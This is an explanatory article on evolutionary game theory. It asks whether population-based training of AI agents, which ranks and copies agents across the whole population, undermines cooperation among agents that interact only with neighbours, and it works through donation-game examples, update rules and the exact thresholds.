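# Population-based training of locally interacting agents: does selection across the whole population destroy cooperation?

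## Local games, copied strategies and the question about AI training

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play games with one another, and in which strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others imitate them. The biologist John Maynard Smith adapted the idea from economists' game theory, and sociologists and anthropologists now use it too, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez recount in *Evolutionary game theory* (2009). Much of the field asks how cooperation can last among individuals who would each do better by exploiting it. One well-studied answer is that cooperators can sometimes survive in clusters when individuals play only with a few neighbours and copy only those neighbours. Population-based training, a method for training many AI agents in parallel, usually ranks agents across the whole population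 and overwrites weak ones with copies of strong ones, wherever they are in the population. Does cooperation die out if agents play only with their neighbours, but the training process copies and deletes them by comparison with the whole population?

### The donation game

The donation game is the simplest game in which the question comes up. A player can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b, or defect, which changes neither payoff. The payoff matrix below follows Hauert and Szabó's *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* (2025), with numbers for b = 3 and c = 1. Each entry is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

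| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Either way, the defector earns 1 more because it avoids the cost of cooperating. But two cooperators earn 2 each, while two defectors earn nothing. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

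Roca and colleagues call a population well-mixed if each individual plays with every other, or at least has the same chance of playing with any of them. If a share x of a large well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. A defector therefore always earns 1 more than a cooperator, for example 1.5 against 0.5 when half the population cooperates. Under the replicator equation, the standard description of selection in a very large population, a strategy grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. The average here is 2x, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate x(3x − 1 − 2x) = −x(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types are present. As cooperators die out, the average payoff falls from as much as 2 to 0. The disadvantage of cooperating is slightly larger in a small population, because a cooperator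 cannot play with itself. If five of ten agents cooperate, a cooperator has four cooperating partners out of nine and a defector has five, which widens the gap from 1 to 1.33.

On a network, cooperators can earn more on average than defectors. In a ring of 100 agents, each agent plays only its two neighbours, and its payoff is the sum from both games. If 20 cooperators stand in one unbroken block, the 18 inside have cooperators on both sides and earn 4 each, while the two at the ends earn 1 each. The two defectors touching the block earn 3 each, and the other 78 defectors earn 0. Cooperators therefore average 3.7 and defectors less than 0.1.

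If the same 20 cooperators are instead scattered around the ring, far enough apart that no defector touches two of them, every cooperator earns −2 and the defectors average 1.5. The total payoff is 80 in both arrangements, but they differ in assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. Whether cooperation lasts on a network therefore depends a great deal on whether blocks of cooperators form and survive, and copying builds these blocks up or breaks them apart.

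### Two graphs and three choices

Most early models used a single network, which meant assuming that agents compete with exactly the agents they play, as *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) noted. In *Evolutionary graph theory*, Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak instead used two graphs, which contain the same agents but may have different links. The interaction graph links agents that play each other, and the replacement graph links agents that can replace one another with copies of themselves.

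There are ordinary reasons why the agents someone interacts with would differ from the agents they copy. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, point out that people's role models are seldom the people they deal with regularly. Hauert and Szabó built an extreme case on a square grid, where each agent plays the four agents directly beside it and competes with the four on the diagonals. Competitors in that model share partners but never play each other. Whole-population copying is a different extreme, combining a sparse interaction graph with a replacement graph that links every agent to every other.

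The mathematics shows where each graph does its work. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), the payoff to agent i, averaged over its partners, is

f_i = −c·s_i + b·Σ_j p_ij·s_j

Here s is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and p_ij is the share of agent i's games that it plays with agent j. Only the interaction graph enters this formula. The replacement graph is used afterwards, when payoffs determine which strategies are copied, but it affects all later payoffs because it determines which strategies are next to each other in the following round.

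Even with two graphs, "global selection" is imprecise because it combines three choices that a designer could make separately. Matchmaking determines which agents play together. The comparison pool is the set of agents whose scores are compared when choosing which to copy or delete. Placement determines where the new copy goes, which may be next to its parent or anywhere in the population.

A designer can choose the scope of comparison and the scope of placement independently. With global comparison and local placement, the designer could rank all 100 agents on the ring, pick a high scorer and put its copy in the neighbouring place. A block of cooperators could then grow or shrink at its ends but could not break up. With local comparison and global placement, each agent would compete only with its two neighbours to reproduce, and the winner's copy would go to a random place on the ring. A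 successful cooperator's offspring would then mostly land among unrelated agents. People might reasonably call either scheme global selection, but it would be surprising if the two had the same effect on cooperation.

### How an agent gets replaced

A replacement graph limits where copies can be placed, but it doesn't determine the comparison pool. The pool depends on the update rule, which is the order in which agents die, reproduce or imitate. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) compared three such rules, and most later theory uses one of them. The examples will use the block of 20 cooperators on the ring.

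Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. If the cooperator at the end of the block dies, the cooperator behind it, which earned 4, competes with the defector in front of it, which earned 3.

Under imitation updating, a random agent reconsiders its strategy and either keeps it or copies a neighbour's, again with probability proportional to fitness. If the last cooperator in the block reconsiders, its strategy has a weight of 1, against 4 for the neighbour on one side and 3 for the neighbour on the other.

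Birth-death updating reverses the order. An agent reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness relative to the whole population, and its copy then replaces a random neighbour. The 18 cooperators inside the block are the most likely to reproduce, but each of their copies replaces another cooperator, which changes nothing.

| Update rule | Agents that compete | Place the copy takes |
|---|---|---|
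| Death-birth | The neighbours of an agent that died | The dead agent's place |
| Imitation | One agent and its neighbours | That agent's place |
| Birth-death | The whole population | A random place next to the parent |

Birth-death updating is thus already half global, because all agents compete with one another but their copies stay nearby. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, note that death-birth and birth-death updating amount to the same process in a well-mixed population, provided that an agent's copy may also take the agent's own place, but typically lead to different results in structured populations. In a large programme of simulations, Roca and colleagues found no general effect of population structure on cooperation, only effects that depend on the game and the update rule together. Applying a result from these models to AI training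 therefore requires checking which update rule produced it.

Readers need two more ideas to follow the theory. One is weak selection, the limit in which game payoffs change an agent's chance of being copied only slightly. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues set fitness at 1 − w + wP, where P is the payoff and w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the game counts. In the death-birth contest between a cooperator with a payoff of 4 and a defector with a payoff of 3, if w = 1, fitness equals payoff and the cooperator wins the place with probability 4/7, or 57%. If w = 0.01, the fitnesses are 1.03 and 1.02, and the cooperator's chance is 50.2%. Theorists defend the assumption by arguing that any one game is usually a small part of what determines an individual's success. They also admit that they use it because the equations are often unsolvable without it.

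The other idea is fixation probability, the chance that the descendants of one mutant take over the whole population. A mutant whose strategy gives it no advantage or disadvantage has a fixation probability of 1/N in a population of N, so 1% among 100 agents. Selection favours cooperation, in the usual sense, if a single cooperator among 99 defectors has a fixation probability above 1%. This standard is modest, since a cooperator with a 1.2% chance of taking over meets it despite failing more than 98 times in 100. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues ran a million simulations per setting to measure such small differences. Meeting the standard doesn't settle whether cooperation does better than defection, because in some games a lone defector among cooperators can also exceed 1/N. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak therefore also ask which of the two fixation probabilities is larger. If mutations are rare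 but keep arising, that comparison shows which strategy the population spends more of its time playing.

### Population-based training, and why the answer matters

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which was developed at DeepMind. Many neural networks learn in parallel, and the algorithm scores them from time to time. In one version, a network in the bottom 20% of the population copies the weights and training settings of a network drawn at random from the top 20%, with the settings slightly altered, and then goes on learning. This is truncation selection, which is a good deal harsher than weak selection. The networks in that paper worked on their tasks alone, so no network's score depended on what the others did. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement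 learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained on the video game Capture the Flag. The agents were rated on the results of games they played with and against each other, and mutated copies of better agents replaced the ones that fell behind. Apart from the learning between rounds of copying, this is very close to an evolutionary game.

Ranking the whole population together can increase cooperation at first. In the ring with its block of 20 cooperators, the top fifth consists of the 18 inner cooperators and the two defectors at the border, while the bottom fifth consists of defectors that earned nothing. One round of truncation selection therefore turns an average of 18 of the 20 overwritten agents into cooperators, which nearly doubles the number of cooperators. Most of the new cooperators land among defectors, however, and those with no cooperating neighbour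 earn −2 going into the next ranking.

This matters in practice to people who train agents, because many of the settings they care about are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends population-based training to discover useful specialised roles in systems of several language-model agents, and classes most real-world systems of this kind as mixed-motive. The method is also spreading to new kinds of agent. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), language models write game-playing strategies as programs. A new program enters a shared pool once it wins 60% of its games against the programs already there, and ratings across the whole pool decide which programs to develop further. This is a sensible way to find strong players in a contest with winners and losers, but in a donation game the same sort of ranking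 would reward an agent for what it took from its partners but not for what it gave them.

If whole-population copying does destroy cooperation, a developer could give agents stable neighbours and then lose the benefit through a default setting in the training code. The developer would probably mistake the resulting defection for a fault in the agents or the environment. If it doesn't, confining copies to a neighbourhood would needlessly slow the spread of good solutions. That could be a serious loss, because spreading them quickly is much of the point of the method. In a toy example where two parallel searches tried to maximise a simple quadratic function, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from copying the better solution, and only a little from altering the settings.

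Existing results are also mixed. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco concluded that in the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the donation game, any mismatch between the two graphs makes cooperation harder to evolve. The 2023 simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* were mostly consistent with this, except in public goods games, where members' contributions are multiplied and shared among the group. There, cooperation fell as the replacement network widened, but with further widening it stopped falling or even recovered.

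Two selfish agents that each follow the gradient of their own payoff typically end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a population of equally selfish learners, each adjusting to the population as a whole, can reach cooperation under some conditions. Agents in that model don't copy each other. In population-based training, agents learn by gradient but are also overwritten with copies of other agents, and the two processes may have opposite effects on cooperation.

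## When copies stay next to their parent

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid and let each player copy whichever neighbour had done best. Cooperation could last indefinitely, although the players had no memory and never adapted their behaviour to a partner. The result started a long line of work on games on grids and networks, and most people who say that local interaction helps cooperation have something like it in mind. But the players in that model also copied locally, and the result depends heavily on how they copied.

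### How clusters survive

In the set-up that Szabó and Fáth describe in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each player plays the eight players around it and, in one version, also itself. A cooperator earns 1 from every cooperator it plays, and a defector earns T, which is somewhat more than 1. Neither earns anything from a defector. The players add up their payoffs, and then all of them switch at the same moment to the strategy of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, counting themselves. These payoffs are slightly more favourable to cooperators than the donation game's, because a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing, but cooperation would still die out in a well-mixed population.

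Where a straight front separates cooperators from defectors, a cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours and itself, so it earns 6, and a cooperator one row further back earns 9. A defector at the front touches three cooperators and earns 3T. If T is below 2, the defector's best-scoring neighbour is a cooperator, so it switches and the cooperators advance. A defector at the corner of a solid block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5T. If T is above 1.8, that beats the 9 that the best-placed cooperators earn, so the cooperators around the corner defect. For T between 1.8 and 2, cooperators therefore gain ground along straight fronts and lose it at corners, and the pattern keeps shifting without either strategy disappearing. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes*, an online simulation, shows the elaborate symmetrical patterns that develop from symmetrical starting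 arrangements.

Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected a year later that real populations don't update simultaneously. When they let players update one at a time, cooperation vanished for one of the values of T Nowak and May had studied. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, revisited this dispute with a much larger set of simulations. They found that timing mattered little for most games, but that it did matter in the region that includes Huberman and Glance's case.

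The copying rule mattered far more. Copying the best neighbour produced a good deal of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, mainly on grids with six or eight neighbours, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. The benefit of the grid practically disappeared when each agent instead compared itself with one random neighbour and, if that neighbour had scored higher, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. So Nowak and May showed that clusters can protect cooperators, but their model is a poor guide to when this happens.

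### One more cooperating neighbour

A more general answer came in 2006, when Ohtsuki and colleagues studied death-birth updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete by payoff for the empty place. They took a large population in which every agent has k neighbours and assumed weak selection. Selection then favours cooperation if

b/c > k

The first step in the derivation is to calculate how much copying makes neighbours alike. We can leave payoffs out of this step because selection is weak. Let q_CC be the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q_CD the chance that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. We then count the links that join two cooperators.

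Suppose a defector dies and the copy of a neighbouring cooperator takes its place. The new cooperator has one neighbour that certainly cooperates, namely its parent. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_CD, since until a moment ago they were neighbours of a defector. The population therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q_CD links between cooperators on average. In the opposite event, a cooperator dies and the copy of a neighbouring defector takes over. The parent wasn't a cooperator, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours was one with probability q_CC, so the population loses (k − 1)q_CC such links. Without selection the two events are equally common, and gains balance losses when

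1 + (k − 1)q_CD = (k − 1)q_CC

So a cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than a defector has, because copies are placed next to their parent.

Suppose an agent dies and one cooperator and one defector compete for its place. Both were neighbours of the dead agent and received the same amount from it, so we can leave that amount out of the comparison. The cooperator receives b(k − 1)q_CC from its other neighbours and loses c for each of its k neighbours. The defector receives b(k − 1)q_CD from its other neighbours and loses nothing. By the equation above, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − ck, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

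For example, suppose each agent has four neighbours and half the population cooperates. Of the three neighbours that count, a cooperator has two that cooperate and a defector has one. If b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the defector earns 5. If b = 3, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3. When only a tenth of the population cooperates, the numbers of cooperating neighbours fall to 1.2 and 0.2, but the difference is still one, so the condition is the same for rare cooperators as for common ones. Having fewer neighbours favours cooperation because a cooperator gains b only once from its extra cooperating neighbour but loses c for each of its k neighbours.

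The ring with its block of 20 cooperators gives the same result without any averaging. With b = 3 and c = 1, if the last cooperator in the block dies, a cooperator that earned 4 competes with a defector that earned 3. If the first defector outside the block dies instead, the last cooperator, which earned 1, competes with a defector that earned 0. Both times, the cooperator earned b − 2c more than the defector, where 2 is the number of neighbours each agent has on a ring.

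On other graphs the derivation is an approximation, because it tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. Ohtsuki and colleagues say it properly describes an infinite tree with no loops. It held up well in their simulations on rings, grids, random networks and networks with a few highly connected hubs, although cooperators often needed a ratio somewhat higher than k. This gap was larger with 100 agents than with 500.

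Later proofs explain most of that gap. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, give the exact weak-selection threshold for a population of N agents with k neighbours each:

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

They prove it for graphs that look the same from every position, and credit Yu-Ting Chen with extending it to all graphs in which everyone has k neighbours. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, the threshold is 98/(25 − 2), or about 4.26. The table shows how the threshold changes, and includes a column for 30 agents because the Capture the Flag population was that size.

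| Neighbours per agent | 30 agents | 100 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.15 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 5.09 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 8 | 16.00 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 10 | 28.00 | 12.25 | 10.38 |

Population size hardly matters when agents have few neighbours, but it matters a lot when they have many. Once each agent is connected to half the population or more, no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. Thirty agents with ten neighbours each are close to well-mixed for this purpose, even though the network may look sparse.

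Most real networks are irregular, and on these the number of neighbours only approximates the threshold. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* derives the threshold for irregular networks too. It uses t_n, the expected time back to the most recent common ancestor of two agents that are n random steps apart. Under death-birth updating, the threshold is t_2/(t_3 − t_1), provided that t_3 is larger than t_1.

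Small changes to a network can shift this threshold a lot. On a star, where every other agent connects only to a central hub, selection never favours cooperation. If a link joins the hubs of two large stars, a ratio of 2.5 is enough. Among 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, 71% allowed cooperation at some ratio. Cooperation did best where agents had one tie much stronger than their others. If that tie is strong enough, the threshold falls almost to 1.

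### Choosing parents from the whole population

Birth-death updating changes only how parents are chosen, picking them by payoff from the whole population. Copies are still placed next to their parents, so clusters still form. But under this rule, weak selection does not favor cooperation, however high the ratio of benefit to cost.

The ring shows why. Copies of the cooperators inside the block change nothing, so only two kinds of agent can move its edge: the last cooperator, which earned 1, and the first defector, which earned 3. In general, the last cooperator earns b − 2c and the first defector earns b, so the defector earns 2c more whatever the benefit. If b were 100, the payoffs would be 98 and 100, and the edge would still be more likely to move inwards than outwards. On a ring, this holds under both strong and weak selection.

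The same thing happens on other graphs. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, as before, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours, but only the cooperator gives up payoff to help its neighbours. With four neighbours, b = 5 and half the population cooperating, the cooperator earns 6 and the defector 10.

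Clustering raises cooperators' payoffs, but it also makes their additional offspring mostly displace other cooperators. These two effects cancel, which biologists call the cancellation effect.

Allen and Nowak's proof shows how exact the cancellation is. Under death-birth updating, an agent's rivals are the other neighbours of an empty place, which are two steps away from it. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than agents two steps away. Under birth-death updating, it has to earn more than its immediate neighbours. Let a_n be the chance that an agent n random steps away has inherited its strategy from the same ancestor. The two conditions are

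Death-birth: −c(a_0 − a_2) + b(a_1 − a_3) > 0

Birth-death: −c(a_0 − a_1) + b(a_1 − a_2) > 0

When mutation is rare, each drop from a_n to a_(n+1) is proportional to Np_n − 1, where p_n is the chance that a random walk is back where it started after n steps. A walk of no steps is certainly back, a walk of one step never is, and a walk of two steps is back with probability 1/k. Substituting these values gives

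Death-birth: −c(N − 2) + b(N/k − 2) > 0

Birth-death: −c(N − 1) − b > 0

The death-birth condition is the threshold in the table. The birth-death condition doesn't depend on k and can't hold for any positive b and c. Dividing it by N − 1 gives a disadvantage of c + b/(N − 1), which equals the gap in a well-mixed population and is 1.33 in the earlier example of ten agents with b = 3 and c = 1. So under weak selection, choosing parents from the whole population by payoff has the same effect on a network of neighbours as it would if every agent played every other. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* reports the same equivalence for a wider class of networks.

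Starting with many cooperators in a favourable arrangement does not help either. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that birth-death updating does not favour cooperation from any starting arrangement, including a large solid block of cooperators.

It would be natural to conclude that global comparison is the culprit. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, were uneasy that so much should hang on whether a birth or a death comes first, since natural populations follow no such order. The order isn't really what matters, though. Allen and Nowak compare six update rules, and their formulas give these thresholds for 100 agents with four neighbours each:

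| Update rule | b/c needed |
|---|---|
| A random agent dies, and its neighbours compete by payoff to replace it | 4.26 |
| A random agent reproduces, and its copy tends to replace a low-scoring neighbour | 4.26 |
| A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, by payoff | 6.56 |
| A random agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour | Never enough |
| High scorers in the whole population reproduce, and a random neighbour dies | Never enough |
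| Low scorers in the whole population die, and a random neighbour replaces them | Never enough |

The second rule, in which births come first, works as well as death-birth updating. Both rules that select only across the whole population fail. The fourth rule also fails, even though it compares only two neighbours, because the two rivals are also partners. Whatever the cooperator gives goes straight to the agent it has to beat. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) similarly explains that death-birth updating succeeds because the rivals are on opposite sides of an empty place and usually don't play each other. The comparison pool therefore has to be small and contain agents that aren't each other's main beneficiaries.

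Allen and Nowak prove that, under birth-death updating, giving agents different neighbours for playing and for copying doesn't rescue cooperation. This undermines a common explanation of the cancellation effect, that agents compete over the same distance at which they help. If that were the only cause, separating the two sets of neighbours should rescue cooperation.

### Local and global selection together

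In each of those six rules, payoffs affect only one step. A training system could select at two steps, for instance by picking a strong agent from the whole population and then overwriting the weakest of its neighbours. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) studied rules of this kind in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* and varied the strength of selection at the global step.

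Their two-level model places a thousand groups, each of about 100 individuals, on a ring. Every individual has a fixed level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Individuals play a donation game with everyone in their own group, and one with level x that meets one with level y earns By − Cx, with B = 2.5 and C = 1. Those with higher payoffs have more offspring, so cooperation always declines within a group.

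The groups play the same game against the groups on either side. A group's level of cooperation is the average of its members' levels, and its payoff is 2.5 times the average level of its two neighbours, minus its own level. A group reproduces by splitting at random into two parts, one of which stays while the other replaces a neighbouring group. Cooperation is at a disadvantage both within groups and between them, and it would not survive in a well-mixed population of groups.

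In the birth-death version, any group on the ring can split, with a probability proportional to e^(σP), where P is the group's payoff and σ sets the strength of global selection. At σ = 0, every group is equally likely to split. One extra unit of payoff makes a group 2.7 times as likely to split at σ = 1, and 55 times as likely at σ = 4, the highest value in the main range tested. The new group then replaces the lower-scoring of the two neighbours. In the death-birth version, low-scoring groups anywhere on the ring are more likely to go extinct, and the higher-scoring neighbour fills the gap. Each run began with an average cooperation level of about one half and lasted up to 50,000 time units, with one update per group per unit on average.

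Ispolatov and colleagues first removed the local step, so that the splitting group replaced a random neighbour. Cooperation collapsed, even when they switched off the games inside groups, and faster as σ rose. At σ = 0, where payoffs had no effect, the level of cooperation drifted around one half. Making the splits more random, which creates more variation for selection to work on, didn't help. Removing the local step from the death-birth version also prevented cooperation.

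With the local step in place, cooperation survived in both versions over a range of settings, including runs in which selection inside the groups was working against it. The effect of global selection was less uniform:

- In the birth-death version without games inside groups, cooperation was highest at σ = 0. The same was true when splits were very random.
- In the birth-death version with games inside groups and less random splits, cooperation was highest with moderate global selection, at σ between about 1 and 2.
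- In the death-birth version, cooperation was always highest at σ = 0, and somewhat lower overall than in the birth-death version.

The paper also reports results for a grid of 50 by 50 groups, each with four neighbours, using the birth-death version with σ = 1 and B raised to 4.5. The average level of cooperation settled at 0.59. Doubling the strength of selection inside groups lowered it to 0.51.

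Ispolatov and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires local selection but not global selection. This is encouraging for AI training because it means comparing agents across the whole population needn't destroy cooperation. Moderate global selection even helped in some runs, presumably because it favoured the groups in which cooperation had declined least.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Local selection was always at full strength, because the worst or best neighbour was certain to be selected, while global selection was probabilistic. The simulations didn't test strict global selection with weak local selection. The benefits were also fairly generous, since 2.5 on a ring and 4.5 on a grid are both just above the thresholds of 2 and 4 that b/c > k gives for ordinary death-birth updating. And in every run the new group landed next to its parent, so the model doesn't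 cover copies that can land anywhere.

### Stronger selection and other games

Most of the exact results above assume weak selection, as does much of the theory of cooperation, according to *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*. In simulations, the threshold in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* remained accurate even when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5%. But replacing the bottom fifth of a population with copies of the top fifth is much stronger selection than that.

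Hauert's simulations give some idea of what happens there. Agents on a 70 by 70 grid played a public goods game in groups of five. A contribution cost slightly more than the contributor's own share of the benefit, so cooperators died out in a well-mixed population. On the grid, about 90% of agents cooperated under death-birth updating and about 18% under birth-death updating. The theory predicts this ranking, but cooperation also persisted under birth-death updating, where the theory never favors it. The weak-selection result is therefore better evidence that choosing parents globally hurts cooperation than that it always eliminates cooperation.

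Strong selection can also make it harder for cooperators to survive. Hauert notes that in the two-player prisoner's dilemma on a grid, cooperators generally last only if the net benefit of mutual cooperation is more than ten times the cost, which in the donation game means a b/c of more than 11. This helps explain why Roca and colleagues saw so little benefit from grids under most copying rules. They averaged over the whole range of prisoner's dilemmas, and games with such a high ratio are a small part of that range. Random changes of strategy (mutations) raise the required ratio further because they put defectors inside clusters of cooperators. Allen and Nowak report that it rose with the mutation rate in every family of graphs examined.

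Local interaction can reduce cooperation in some games. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and either can clear it. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The best response is to do the opposite of one's partner, so a well-mixed population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. A grid can push the share of cooperators below that level, because a cooperator does reasonably well beside a defector and so gains less from being in a compact cluster. In one of Hauert's settings, half of a well-mixed population would have cooperated, but when agents on a grid copied better-scoring neighbours, only about a third did, in thin filaments instead of solid blocks. With the same payoffs, both birth-death and death-birth updating raised cooperation above one half.

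## When copies can be placed anywhere

In every model so far, a new copy appeared next to its parent. If copies can appear anywhere in the population, a successful cooperator's copy does not have the neighbours that made its parent successful.

### A ring of twelve agents

In this example, 12 agents are numbered 1 to 12 around a ring, with b = 3 and c = 1. Agents 1 to 4 cooperate and the rest defect. Each agent plays its two neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Agents 2 and 3 each have two cooperating neighbours and earn 4, while agents 1 and 4 earn 1 each, so cooperators average 2.5. Agents 5 and 12, the defectors next to cooperators, earn 3 each and the other six defectors earn nothing, so defectors average 0.75.

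Now the two best agents, 2 and 3, overwrite two of the worst. Six defectors tie for worst, and we can suppose that the copies land on 7 and 9. The ring now has six cooperators instead of four, but the two new ones have only defectors as neighbors and score −2 each. Agent 8, the defector between them, earns 6, the highest score on the ring. Cooperators now average 1.0 and defectors 3.0.

| Agents that cooperate | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Highest score |
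|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 4 (cooperators 2 and 3) |
| 1 to 4, 7 and 9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6 (defector 8) |
| 1 to 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4 (cooperators 2 to 5) |

The last row shows the ring if the same two copies had extended the block. The averages are exactly reversed, but the total payoff is 24 in both cases.

Suppose instead that each agent copies the best scorer among itself and its two neighbours. Agent 4 earned 1, and its neighbours are a cooperator that earned 4 and a defector that earned 3, so it copies the cooperator and keeps cooperating. Agent 5 earned more than either of its neighbours, so it keeps defecting. The same happens at the other end of the block, and the ring does not change.

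The example shows how scattering removes the cooperators' advantage, but it doesn't prove that they die out. In the next round the two worst agents are the newcomers at 7 and 9, so none of the original block is overwritten yet. Defectors can even rank highest without becoming more common. If only agents 1 and 2 cooperate, they earn 1 each, the defectors on either side of them earn 3 each, and everyone else earns nothing. The two top defectors then overwrite other defectors, and this can repeat forever. Determining whether selection works against cooperators in general requires averaging over all the arrangements that copying produces.

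### How much the two graphs overlap

In *Evolutionary graph theory*, Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out what happens when agents play one set of neighbours and copy another. Three numbers matter. Each agent plays h others, copies of g others can replace it, and l agents belong to both groups. For death-birth updating, weak selection and a large population, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > hg/l

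If agents play and copy exactly the same neighbours, then h, g and l all equal k, and the condition becomes b/c > k.

The argument behind b/c > k also explains the new condition. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector does among the other agents it can exchange copies with. Only copying makes agents alike, so agents that only play each other are no more alike than two agents picked at random from the population. The extra cooperator therefore helps only if it is also a partner, which it is with probability l/g. The cooperator gains bl/g from it on average and loses c for each of its h partners, so the gain exceeds the loss when b/c > hg/l.

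Suppose each agent plays four others, and copies of those four and of some more distant agents can replace it. Then h and l are both 4, and the threshold is g. Each additional agent that can supply a copy raises the required benefit-to-cost ratio by one, even though each agent still plays only four others. With 20 possible parents, the benefit must be more than 20 times the cost.

Cooperation does worse when fewer of an agent's possible parents are also its partners. If an agent has four partners and four possible parents, and only one agent is both, the threshold is 16. If none are both, selection doesn't favour cooperation at any ratio.

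The condition treats h and g alike, so playing 4 agents and copying from 20 is as bad for cooperation as playing 20 and copying from 4. Imitation updating breaks this symmetry because an agent may also keep its own strategy, depending on how well it does against the others. The threshold is then h(g + 2)/l. If the overlap l is 4, the threshold is 22 for an agent that plays 4 agents and can copy from 20, and 30 for one that plays 20 and can copy from 4.

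Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth condition on random networks of 100 and 500 agents. For each setting they generated 3,000 pairs of graphs and ran 5,000 simulations on each, always starting with one cooperator among defectors. The results agreed well with the theory, and exchanging h and g did not change the threshold. The highest ratio of cost to benefit that cooperators could bear was slightly lower than predicted, by about 0.018 with 100 agents and by 0.0035 with 500.

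An exact result from Allen and Nowak accounts for this discrepancy. For pairs of graphs that look the same from every position (and meet one further technical condition), selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating if

b/c > (N − 2)/(Nl/(hg) − 2)

When the approximate threshold is 8, for example, the exact formula lowers the highest bearable cost by 0.0179 times the benefit with 100 agents and by 0.0035 times the benefit with 500. The table shows the approximate and exact results for agents with four partners, all of which are also possible parents.

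| Possible parents per agent | Very large population | 100 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.26 | 5.09 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.33 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.5 | 56.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 32.7 | Never |
| Everyone else | Approximation fails | Never | Never |

As with a single graph, cooperation becomes impossible once the number of possible parents reaches half the population, or 50 for 100 agents and 15 for 30. *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023) gives the same limit for a wider family of rules, in which the agent facing replacement also has some weight in the competition to fill its place.

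### When everyone can replace everyone

The approximate condition requires a population much larger than g, which is impossible when every agent can replace every other, because g is then N − 1. The exact formula above still works, but only for very regular interaction graphs. The appendix to *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a more general formula for any interaction graph, and the result for whole-population copying follows from it in a few lines.

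Like the threshold for irregular networks, the formula compares times back to a common ancestor. Start from a random agent and take n random steps on the replacement graph, then m random steps on the interaction graph. Let τ(n,m) be the expected time back to the common ancestor of the agent at the start and the agent at the end. It is zero if the walk ends where it began. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, selection favours cooperation if

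−c·τ(2,0) + b·[τ(2,1) − τ(0,1)] > 0

An agent's rivals are two steps away on the replacement graph, so the benefit helps cooperators only if an agent's partners are more closely related to it than its rivals' partners are.

Suppose now that each agent is equally likely to replace any other agent, and that no agent replaces or plays itself. We need four quantities.

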